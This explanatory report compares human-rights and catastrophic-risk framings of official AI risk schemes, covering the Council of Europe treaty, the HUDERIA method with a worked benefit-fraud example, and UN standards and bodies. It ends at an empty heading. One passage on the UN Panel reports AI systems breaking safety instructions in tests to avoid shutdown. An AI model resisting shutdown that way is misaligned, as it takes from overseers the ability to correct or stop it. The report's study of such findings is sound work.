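# Human Rights and Catastrophic Risk in Official AI Risk Schemes

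## What the two framings are and the terms they use

Governments and intergovernmental bodies classify the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to decide what to forbid, test or leave alone. The two main starting points for their classifications are the rights of the people AI affects and the worst harm the most capable AI could do.

Suppose two officials examine the same large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents. One works for a welfare ministry whose offices want to use the model to sort benefit claims. She needs to know whether it will treat claimants unfairly, including whether people with foreign surnames lose payments more often than others and whether claimants who lose out can learn why and appeal. The other works for a security agency. He needs to know whether the model could help someone with modest training make a biological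 weapon. Both would call their work a risk assessment, but the model could pass one and fail the other, and neither official would have much use for the other's report.

The welfare official works within a rights-centred scheme, an official classification based on which legally protected rights an AI activity could harm, and whose. The security official works within a catastrophe-centred scheme, which is based on the AI capabilities or events that could cause mass death, very large damage or a threat to national security. The labels describe where a scheme starts, and several real schemes contain elements of both.

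### Risk as probability and severity

The two framings can use the same formula for risk. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, as worded in *Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions. The Council of Europe, a 46-state European human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses the same two factors in its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under this treaty, states fit their measures to the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

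So the formula cannot be what divides the framings. The division lies in what each side counts as a harm, and in how anyone could measure the two factors. Take some invented figures. A system for sorting claims has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly stopping payments to 20,000 people, and a model has a one-in-a-million chance of helping to cause 20 million deaths. Multiplication gives an expected 2,000 wrongly stopped payments in one case and 20 deaths in the other. Somebody still has to decide how many stopped payments weigh as much as a death, and nothing in the formula settles that. (The Act's word is "combination", which does not even require multiplication.)

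The two probabilities also differ in how they can be estimated. A ministry can estimate the first from past claims, but there is no such record for the second. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) treats the probability of some catastrophic harms as unknown and unquantifiable, so that much discussion of risk is really about uncertainty. It also argues that any ranking of risks reflects a view of what is desirable, and that tiers such as "unacceptable" and "high" reproduce existing power structures. The paper makes this criticism of use tiers like the EU's, but a list of dangerous capabilities is also a ranking and is open to the same criticism.

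Human rights practitioners judge the severity of a harm by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people suffer it) and whether it can be remedied. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025), from the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, turns part of this into a procedure. Assessors choose a task that is likely to endanger rights in a given setting, design metrics for scope, scale and likelihood, and then interpret the results for particular rights. Its case study is language models in political journalism. Catastrophic risk, by contrast, means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and some statutes set a numerical threshold for it. Twenty thousand wrongly stopped payments have a wide scope and may ruin some of the people affected, but they would not come near a threshold based on deaths.

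### What makes a harm a matter of rights

People can suffer harm without anyone breaching their rights. A legal right needs a holder, a duty-bearer who owes the holder something, and a remedy for when the duty-bearer fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* describes most human rights as claim rights, which impose duties on someone. OHCHR's *Frequently Asked Questions on a Human Rights-Based Approach to Development Cooperation* (2006), a guide from the UN human rights office, sorts those duties into three kinds. A state must respect rights by not interfering with them, protect them against third parties, and fulfil them by taking steps to realise them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to an effective remedy*, commits states to providing a remedy to anyone whose Covenant rights are violated,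 even when the violator was acting officially.

The benefit claimant fits this structure easily. She has rights to social security and equal protection of the law, the state owes her both, and her remedy is an appeal. In international law, these are human rights. In EU law, entitlements of this kind are called fundamental rights, and the EU Charter lists them.

The weapon fits the human rights framing less easily, because nobody can name in advance the people whose rights would be harmed, and a remedy after a mass killing is worth little. But the right to life is also on the UN list, so a death from a weapon harms a right, and the state's duty to protect people from others (which lawyers call a positive obligation) clearly applies.

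Rights do not always prevail over security either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher James Griffin's view that human rights are "resistant to trade-offs, but not too resistant", and OHCHR accepts that states may limit some of them for national security, public order or public health. OHCHR holds that all rights are equally important, while the encyclopedia reports a general view that life outweighs privacy when the two conflict. On OHCHR's view, a rights-centred scheme that gave priority to preventing mass death would have to justify this by the severity of the harm, because the right to life does not outrank the others.

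### Models and systems

The officials also examine different objects. An AI model is the trained component, and an AI system is the product built on it and used for some purpose. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to find where the boundary lies. They found 83 definitions of a system and related terms and 43 of a model, with much ambiguity between them. They propose that, for present-day neural networks, a model consists of its trained parameters and their architecture, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. Under this definition, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot and a database that it consults both belong to the system. Similarly, under *Recital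 97* of the AI Act, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface.

Rights-centred schemes mostly attach duties to systems and uses because unfairness can enter through any part of a system. In a welfare office, those parts include the eligibility instructions, the claims database and the clerk's screen. Catastrophe-centred schemes mostly attach duties to models because knowledge such as how to grow a pathogen is stored in the trained parameters and goes wherever the model goes. The AI Act covers both approaches. It uses "high-risk AI system" for a system whose use or product type makes safeguards mandatory, and "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many kinds of task and fit into many systems. "Systemic risk" is a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced of these models. British and American texts instead use the term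 "frontier models" for those among the most capable in existence, and each law defines the category differently.

The boundary between a model and the application built on it can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material, and attributed the fault to the application rather than the underlying model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train it. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have remained embedded in the model.

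People disagree about where officials should intervene. Supporters of work on models argue that action during training and release can reduce the risk from all later uses of a model, especially misuse. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, describes many of the criticisms of that approach as compelling. It distinguishes hazards, which are possibilities of future harm, from harms that have happened, and argues that officials should start with the harm and work back to the hazards. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood-control system because they saw the broken levee as the hazard, though weakened public services had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. Starting from the harm works well for benefit claims, where much depends on clerks and appeals. It is harder to do for a weapon that nobody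 has yet built with a model's help, because there is no past harm to start from.

### The schemes and their legal force

| Scheme | Starting point | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention | Rights, democracy, rule of law | Binding on states that become parties |
| UN human rights treaties | Rights | Binding on states that ratify them |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Rights | Voluntary for companies |
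| EU AI Act: prohibited and high-risk uses | Rights, health and safety | Binding law |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Both | Binding law, with a voluntary Code of Practice |
| UK AI Security Institute | Dangerous capabilities | An agency's work programme |
| US guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI | Rights and safety | Binding on the agencies |
| US AI Risk Management Framework | Both | Voluntary |
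| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Capabilities and national security | An agency's work programme |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | State statutes |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Discrimination | State statute |

The AI Act is binding, but its duties apply in stages. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, lists February 2025 for the prohibitions, August 2025 for general-purpose models, and August 2026 as the "original" date for many high-risk uses. The table also shows that both framings have produced statutes and non-binding documents, so the difference between them is not that one leads to law and the other to laboratory work.

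### Three answers and their tests

The two framings may conflict, complement each other, or only reflect different mandates, meaning the legal powers and purposes of the bodies that use them.

Digital rights campaigners tend to see the two framings as conflicting. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* treats the growing influence of groups concerned with existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival, as a threat to rights-based governance. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that the prospect of superintelligence comes to seem more urgent than democratic governance. Part of its evidence is funding, such as the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research focused on alignment. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a related point at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain when she asked whether explicit deepfakes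 from an abusive partner are not "existential" for the woman they threaten, as Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* recounts.

A large sum spent on one framing does not show that the other lost anything, and Open Philanthropy's money is private. A government that moved staff or budget from rights work to catastrophe work would be better evidence of conflict, as would a bill that lost its duties on discrimination as it gained duties on weapons. Two duties that no developer could meet together would be stronger evidence still, for instance if a rule to search users' conversations for weapon-making conflicted with a privacy rule. Governments that adopted the catastrophic-risk framing without weakening the rights framing would be evidence against conflict. Timing alone proves little either way, since a new government may cut rights duties and expand security work for separate reasons.

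Some publications treat the two framings as complementary. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says existing frameworks sort risks by source, consequence, setting and governance requirements, and treats these as complementary ways to identify the main risks. Its own list includes crime, threats to reliable information, and catastrophe. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* adds the political argument that visible short-term safety gains can sustain investment against existential risk, although a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research.

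It is easy to put both kinds of harm on one list. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, as the European Commission reproduces it, already includes breaches of fundamental-rights obligations alongside deaths and the disruption of critical infrastructure. For the framings to complement each other in practice, each would have to cover harms that the other misses, and findings made under one would have to inform decisions made under the other. For example, a security agency's test of a model might lead a welfare ministry to change its impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system could harm and how. Evidence that the framings do not complement each other would include harms that neither covers, or a listed category of harm that nobody tests for or enforces.

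The most legalistic explanation for the two framings is that each body classifies AI risk according to its mandate. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confines the convention's focus to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and notes that the treaty does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negotiating the convention within the Council of Europe affected how it covers public authorities and private actors. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, calls the AI Act product safety legislation at heart. If mandates explain the difference, a body's classification should follow from its founding powers and change only when they do. It would be strong evidence against this explanation if an agency changed its framing after an election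 without a change in its legal powers, or if two bodies with similar powers used different classifications.

Broad mandates make the test harder. Article 1 of the AI Act, in the text that the Emerging Technology Observatory publishes, lists the law's purposes as improving the internal market, supporting innovation and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Almost any classification could follow from that list, so it doesn't explain why one was chosen over another.

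The mandate answer concerns why the framings differ, while the conflict and complement answers concern what happens once they do. Mandates could therefore account for the whole difference between the two officials even if their ministries ended up competing for the same budget. To show that the framings *only* reflect mandates, one would have to show that legal powers explain the choice of framing and that this choice makes little difference to which harms governments act on.

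## The Council of Europe convention and its method for assessing risks to rights

The Framework Convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and Article 1 sets the aim of making those activities "fully consistent" with all three. A system that performed badly without affecting any of them would fall outside the treaty. Because the treaty includes democracy and the rule of law, it covers more than harm to individuals. A flood of AI-generated false news before an election, for example, could fall under it even if no voter could show that her own rights were violated.

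The treaty applies to the whole lifecycle of an AI system. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) gives eight examples of lifecycle activities, from planning and data collection to deployment and retirement. The drafters wanted the treaty to cover future risks as well as present ones, but not to create new rights. Its purpose is to make states apply their existing obligations to AI. A state must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so it may conclude that its current laws on discrimination and data protection are enough.

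The convention grew out of the work of a committee that the Council of Europe ran from 2019 to 2021. A successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated it with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The drafters list the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, among the texts that inspired them. But their own examples of serious risks are discrimination, damage to democratic processes, loss of dignity and autonomy, and repression by states, and do not include weapons of mass destruction.

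### What a state must do

A state that joins the treaty must apply it to its public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) lets the state either apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" against the same risks. The state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it may change the declaration at any time.

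The second option is loose because, according to the explanatory report, a state can meet its binding duty to address private-sector risks through administrative or even voluntary measures. The drafters expect states that choose this option to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolves. Banks could therefore face enforceable rules in one state and a voluntary code in another, even though both states have the same treaty duty.

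The provisions on remedies are more specific. Under Article 14, states must provide accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, to the extent that their international obligations already require them. States must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, and that the people affected receive enough information to contest a decision and have an effective way to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, and the drafters give human review before or after a decision as an example. Under the same article, states must also seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

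These duties apply only where a system "significantly" affects human rights, and the information duty covers only decisions that the system made or "substantially informed". Each state decides what those words mean, consistently with its human rights law. A government could argue that a fraud score was only one item in a clerk's file and did not substantially inform her decision. That argument would be weak if clerks nearly always followed the score, but a claimant would need the documentation to show that they did.

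Article 16 requires states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. They must take account of a system's context and intended use, and of the severity and probability of its possible impacts. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake and require tests before first use. This work, including monitoring and documentation, continues throughout the system's lifecycle. A state may impose these tasks on everyone who builds or runs AI, or only for certain categories of system.

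The same article requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or another measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty itself bans no uses, so each state decides first whether a use is incompatible and then whether a ban is the right response. The drafters reserve bans for unacceptable risks and advise states to review any ban in case the risk later falls. A state could therefore comply by carefully examining a practice such as mass facial recognition and leaving it legal.

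Enforcement depends mainly on the states. Each must set up or designate an independent oversight body with adequate powers and resources, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the treaty. The treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security.

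### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and so far it has one, from the EU, which ratified on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are. Once the requirement is met, three months must pass, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the treaty would not be in force until April 2027.

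Nobody had ratified the treaty by November 2025, so the web pages that say it entered into force that month cannot be right. The change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* shows signatures from 2025 and early 2026, then the EU's ratification in May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and no ratification after the EU's.

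The United Kingdom and the United States signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Neither country has ratified or declared how it would deal with private companies. A signature shows an intention to join, and under the general law of treaties a signatory should not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Signing does not oblige either country to carry out the assessments in Article 16 or provide the remedies in Article 14.

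Only three signatories have made declarations on private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, which sorts systems into tiers by their use. The EU adds that its other laws may contribute.

| Signatory | Signed | Ratified | Declaration on private companies |
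|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 5 September 2024 | 15 May 2026 | Applies the treaty through the AI Act |
| Norway | 5 September 2024 | No | Applies the treaty's obligations directly |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025 | No | Will take other appropriate measures |
| United Kingdom | 5 September 2024 | No | None |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | No | None |

Under the EU's declaration, the treaty's effect on European companies depends largely on the AI Act, which the EU can amend. If the EU removed a duty from the Act, companies would be free of it at once. The treaty would still oblige the EU to address the underlying risk, but someone would have to show that the remaining law no longer did so.

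### How HUDERIA works

Article 16 requires states to assess risks but does not prescribe a method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers one, as guidance for public authorities and companies on assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems for human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The guidance has no legal effect, and states may use a different method or only parts of this one.

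The general part, the Methodology, is complete. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it on 28 November 2024, and the Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. The more detailed part, the Model, is unfinished. The committee adopted five sets of resources for the first of the method's four steps on 5 November 2025, and the ministers approved them on 25 February 2026. When the Council published the combined text in April 2026, it had not yet adopted the resources on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities.

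Assessors judge every possible harm by its probability and its severity, which in human rights practice consists of scale, scope and reversibility. Under HUDERIA, scale takes account of people who would suffer the harm more acutely than others, scope includes how long the effects last, and reversibility includes how much effort recovery would take. Assessors may estimate probability from data, expert judgement or both.

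HUDERIA contains no formula for combining the four variables, so an authority may use numbers, a risk matrix or a set of rules. The Council of Europe suggests only that the chosen method take account of grave harms to a few people as well as slight harms to many. For democracy and the rule of law, it suggests considering widespread and lasting effects.

The method has four steps, which assessors may reorder or use separately. The first is a context-based risk analysis, known as COBRA, which ends with a decision on whether the system needs closer study. If it does, assessors consult the people it could affect, carry out a fuller risk and impact assessment, and draw up a mitigation plan.

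### A benefit-fraud tool in four steps

Suppose a welfare authority handles 400,000 benefit claims a year, each from a different person, and wants software to score them for fraud. The software would flag the 5% with the highest scores, and the authority would suspend payment on those claims while caseworkers investigated. The figures in this example are invented.

COBRA starts with background research. The authority's team writes down what the tool is for, what data it uses, how much of the decision a human makes and whom it could affect. The team then looks for risk factors, meaning conditions that go with a higher chance of harm without necessarily causing it. HUDERIA's checklists cover the setting in which a system will work, its design and its deployment. Several entries apply directly:

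- The tool would operate nationally in a field where many people are already vulnerable. The Council of Europe uses benefit-eligibility tools as examples of both conditions.
- Its training data come from past investigations, which may have concentrated on certain neighbourhoods or nationalities. Even if the team deleted nationality from the data, a postcode could act as a proxy for it.
- A single accuracy figure could hide the difference between missing a fraudster and suspending an honest claimant.
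- Caseworkers may come to rely on the score so heavily that their oversight exists only on paper.

Next, the team maps the possible impacts. HUDERIA lists seventeen areas of concern and matches them to sectors. For access to public benefits, the matching areas include privacy, equality, property, social security and children. They do not include justice and its administration, although the description of that area discusses the power of public bodies over people's lives. The lists are only illustrative, and the team should add this area because it covers the problem of a claimant who cannot find out why her money stopped.

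COBRA ends with triage. The team can stop the assessment if the tool is unlikely to affect rights or if its impacts are insignificant or unlikely. It can also abandon the tool as incompatible with human rights. To help with this choice, the guidance includes "zero questions" about whether anyone should build the system at all, such as whether existing methods would do the job better. If checking claims against tax records would find most of the fraud, for example, a predictive score might not be worth the extra risk. Here the team finds a case for the tool but also serious possible impacts, so it continues the assessment and runs a pilot in which nobody loses payments because of a score.

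Stakeholder engagement has five parts. The team identifies the affected groups, reflects on its own position, sets objectives, chooses a method and consults the groups. These might include disabled claimants, single parents and people born abroad, and the team should pay special attention to those with little influence over the design. To reflect on its position, the team asks what its members are likely to overlook. Fraud analysts with steady salaries may regard a six-week suspension as an inconvenience. A welfare adviser could tell them that some tenants would lose their homes in that time, which would change the team's assessment of scale and reversibility.

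The third step examines how each harm could come about and then scores it again with better information. In the pilot, the tool flags 20,000 claims and caseworkers find fraud in 6,000 of them. The other 14,000 claimants would have lost their payments wrongly. People born abroad make up 60,000 of the 400,000 claimants but 6,300 of the 14,000. HUDERIA calls the share of a group that suffers an impact its level of exposure:

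- People born abroad: 6,300 ÷ 60,000 = 10.5%
- All other claimants: 7,700 ÷ 340,000 = about 2.3%

A person born abroad is thus more than four times as likely to be an honest claimant whose payment is suspended, a difference that the total of 14,000 does not show. The difference does not by itself prove unlawful discrimination, since the groups might differ in other relevant ways, but the team can use it to decide what to investigate.

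Finally, the team chooses measures from a hierarchy. It should avoid a harm if it can, then reduce it, then restore people to their earlier situation, and pay compensation only where the other measures are impossible or ineffective. HUDERIA's template places the area of concern, the impact, the assessment and the response side by side. Completed for the fraud tool, it might look like this:

| Area of concern | Possible impact | Assessment | Response |
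|---|---|---|---|
| Social security | Honest claimants lose their income for weeks | Grave for people without savings; 14,000 people a year; hard to reverse after an eviction; almost certain | Continue payments until a caseworker finds fraud |
| Equality | People born abroad face far more wrongful suspensions | Grave; 6,300 people a year; repeated errors may damage trust for good; very likely | Remove proxies for origin, test again, and drop the tool if the gap persists |
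| Privacy | The authority combines tax, housing and family records | Moderate; all 400,000 claimants; hard to undo once offices share the data; certain | Use only records that improve the detection of fraud |
| Justice | Claimants cannot learn why they came under suspicion | Serious; up to 20,000 people a year; reversible if an appeal comes quickly; likely | Give reasons, a human review and a route of appeal |

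If the authority wrongly suspends someone's benefits despite these measures, it should repay the money, correct their record and compensate them for losses that repayment cannot undo. The plan also lists who is responsible for each measure and when the team will reassess the tool, since changes such as new benefit rules could make old data misleading.

The example shows that the method can reveal a lot about a familiar kind of system, but its weakness is the discretion it leaves to its users. The authority that wants the tool chooses how to combine the variables, whether to consult claimants and how much risk to accept. A determined team could complete every step and still approve a tool that wrongly suspends thousands of people. The treaty's requirement of independent oversight would provide a check, but only once the treaty is in force and in states that have ratified it.

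### A model that could help make a weapon

Suppose a company is about to release a general-purpose model, and an assessor fears that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The treaty can cover this case because the right to life is at stake and the drafters kept "dual use" systems in scope insofar as they are intended for purposes other than national security. HUDERIA's checklists also include misuse by malicious actors, repurposing and "capability escalation", so the assessor would have good reason to record the danger.

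She would have more trouble with the context. The fraud tool has one purpose and one known group of claimants, while the general-purpose model could serve thousands of purposes, including a dangerous one that the company never intended. None of HUDERIA's seventeen areas mentions weapons. The closest is physical and mental integrity, whose legal references include the right to life, but its examples of AI risks are problems like opaque decisions, faulty design and manipulation. An assessor who worked only from the examples could easily miss the risk of a biological weapon.

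Once she had identified the danger, she could easily assess three of the variables. The scale is extreme, the scope could be global, and deaths are irreversible. Exposure would be less useful than it was for the fraud tool, because an epidemic could reach almost anyone. It would still matter for planning, since people in crowded housing or without health care might be at greater risk.

The method works least well for estimating probability. HUDERIA bases the estimate largely on the available information that a risk will materialise, but an unprecedented attack has no past record or pilot to provide that information. At triage, assessors may stop if impacts are "insignificant or unlikely". Read literally, this would let the company end its assessment because an attack was improbable, even if it could kill millions. HUDERIA's flexible approach to triage would also let the company adopt a rule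 that any plausible route to mass death leads to a full assessment, but the guidance does not require one.

The assessor would also need to consult different people. Future victims cannot identify themselves, so she would consult biologists and security specialists instead. HUDERIA allows for outside experts, but it also advises communicating findings publicly, which could be dangerous if the findings described how to get past the model's safeguards. She would have to publish less, so affected people could examine less of her reasoning.

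Only avoidance and reduction would be left of the mitigation hierarchy, since a remedy after a mass killing is worth little. Both depend heavily on action before release, when the developer can still withhold the model or remove dangerous knowledge from it. But Article 3(3) of the treaty exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless tests could themselves interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters add that if a system later becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply too. States must also share relevant information about risks that arise in research. Even so, a developer could hold a dangerous model for months before the main duties clearly applied, and a thief could steal it during that time.

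Article 16's provision on bans is similarly awkward, because it concerns uses of AI. A ban on using AI to design a biological weapon would add little to existing criminal law. To stop a company from releasing a model because of the model's capabilities, a state would have to rely on the article's reference to "other appropriate measures" or on its own law. Article 22 leaves room for this by letting parties grant wider protection than the treaty requires.

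The assessor lacks a measurement of how much the model would help an attacker. Specialists could provide one by testing the model on relevant tasks and comparing the results with what people can achieve without it. HUDERIA contains no such test, though the Council of Europe designed it to work alongside other technical frameworks. The assessor could enter the specialists' findings under probability and use them to decide whether the company should release the model.

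## UN human rights standards and the right to life

The company in that example already has human rights responsibilities, whatever happens to the Council of Europe's treaty. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) apply to every company in every country. The Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body, endorsed them the same year. They cover a state's duty to protect human rights, a company's responsibility to respect them, and access to a remedy for people whose rights are harmed. The UN cannot enforce the principles against companies, but later methods, including HUDERIA, use the same test of severity.

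### How a company ranks harms

Principle 17 describes human rights due diligence as a continuing process in which a company assesses the harm that its work does or could do to people's rights, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action worked, and reports publicly on what it has done. The company must also consider harms that it does not cause itself. For example, a developer that sells a language model to a welfare ministry should consider what the clerks do with it, because a business relationship links their decisions to the developer's product. A thief who steals the model has no such relationship with the developer, so the thief's acts would fall within the developer's due diligence only if it accepted that poor security could contribute to them.

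Principle 14 lets small firms use simpler procedures than large ones, unless they could cause severe harm. Its commentary defines severity by scale, scope and whether the harm can be remedied. OHCHR's *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights*, a guide to interpreting the Principles, adds that a harm can be severe by just one of these criteria. For example, a sexual deepfake of one child is narrow in scope, but it is grave and nobody can fully undo it.

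Under Principle 24, companies that cannot address all their harms at once should start with the most severe, or with those that delay would make irremediable. A company judges severity by comparing its own harms with each other, and the principle sets no threshold in deaths or dollars.

A developer might find three faults in a model before release. The model gives women slightly worse career advice than men, which would affect many users but which an update could correct. It occasionally reveals home addresses from its training data, which could help a violent former partner find someone. Outside biologists also see a remote chance that it could help someone make a pathogen. If the developer ranked these faults by multiplying probability by severity, the order would depend on a probability for the pathogen that nobody can supply. Under Principle 24, the pathogen risk comes first and the leaked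 addresses second. OHCHR accepts that probability can affect the order in some circumstances but treats severity as the main factor.

As written, the Guiding Principles handle an unlikely catastrophe better than HUDERIA, which lets assessors stop when an impact is unlikely. But almost any product could cause mass death in some far-fetched scenario, and the Principles set no minimum plausibility to keep such scenarios from being ranked first. They also give little guidance on what to do after the ranking. A company that ranked the pathogen first could add a filter, delay the release or cancel it, and defend any of these responses as consistent with Principle 24.

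### Generative AI risks, right by right

OHCHR's B-Tech project applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. In 2023, it published a *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. The taxonomy has ten headings: freedom from physical and psychological harm, equality, privacy, property, freedom of thought, freedom of expression, participation in public affairs, work, the rights of the child, and culture, art and science. Under each heading, it gives examples of how generative AI could affect people's enjoyment of that right.

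The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* gives the project's reasons for this arrangement. Rights direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, and they provide agreed norms and a shared language. The arrangement includes people whom a test of a model's capabilities would miss. For instance, an illustrator whose drawings a company used for training could look under property or culture, and a translator who lost her job could look under work.

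B-Tech has no heading for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, because it groups harms by what people lose rather than by what goes wrong with the technology. An engineered epidemic would belong under freedom from physical and psychological harm, in the same group as online harassment. The right to life has no heading of its own, and neither do the rights to health, social security and a fair trial, so the benefit claimant's case would also be hard to classify.

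A developer could therefore enter a catastrophe in B-Tech's list once it had identified one, but its engineers could not learn from the headings which capabilities to test. A project that B-Tech and BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, launched on 8 July 2026 might help. It aims to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products (Global Network Initiative, *Governing AI Together*, 2026). In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment*, BSR already bases its assessments on the Guiding Principles' test of severity.

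### The General Assembly, the Panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI, without a vote. The United States had proposed it. The Assembly called on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. The title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but the test for giving up a system is based on human rights. Much of the remaining text deals with development and the gap between rich and poor countries. The resolution excludes military AI and does not bind states.

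Six months later, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on digital technology. They pledged to identify and mitigate risks in ways that advance development and the "full enjoyment of human rights". They also promised a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, now called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly established both through resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025.

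The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The Panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026 in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A full report is due in 2027.

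The Panel uses both the human rights and catastrophic risk framings, largely in separate parts of the report. In its summary, it warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management could lead to catastrophic outcomes, and that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel also describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data.

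The sections on human rights deal mainly with privacy, discrimination, children, access to information and access to justice. The Panel reports an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It recommends human rights due diligence and impact assessments throughout an AI system's lifecycle, and cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a basis for a practical method.

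Neither of the report's two sections on human rights lists the right to life. The Panel documents deaths linked to chatbots that encouraged suicidal users, but treats them as a problem of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It treats biological attacks as a security issue. The report therefore covers harms that a human rights or catastrophic risk framing alone might miss, which is some evidence that the two are complementary. But the Panel does not use its findings on catastrophe to say what states owe people under human rights law.

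Resolution 79/325 confines the Panel to non-military matters, so the Panel leaves out autonomous weapons and the military side of chemical and biological misuse. Within the civilian domain, the resolution did not require the Panel to choose between framing AI risk as a matter of human rights and as a matter of catastrophic risk, and the Panel used both framings.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports. The United Nations had planned separate themes for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and for human rights, but only human rights has its own place among the results. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* summarises:

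- AI has both promise and wide-ranging implications, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access to it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and others must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the AI lifecycle.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a place to cooperate.

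None of the four points on the co-chairs' list of shared positions mentions catastrophe or loss of control, although the Panel had warned of catastrophic outcomes five days earlier. Delegates may still have discussed these subjects, because the list leaves out whatever delegations disagreed about.

The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* asks governments to ground all discussions of AI governance in human rights standards. According to the United Nations transcript, Costa Rica's delegation asked for shared terms and comparable risk classifications before the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. A common classification would require governments to decide whether a weapons risk and a risk to rights belong on the same scale.

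### The argument that the right to life already covers catastrophe

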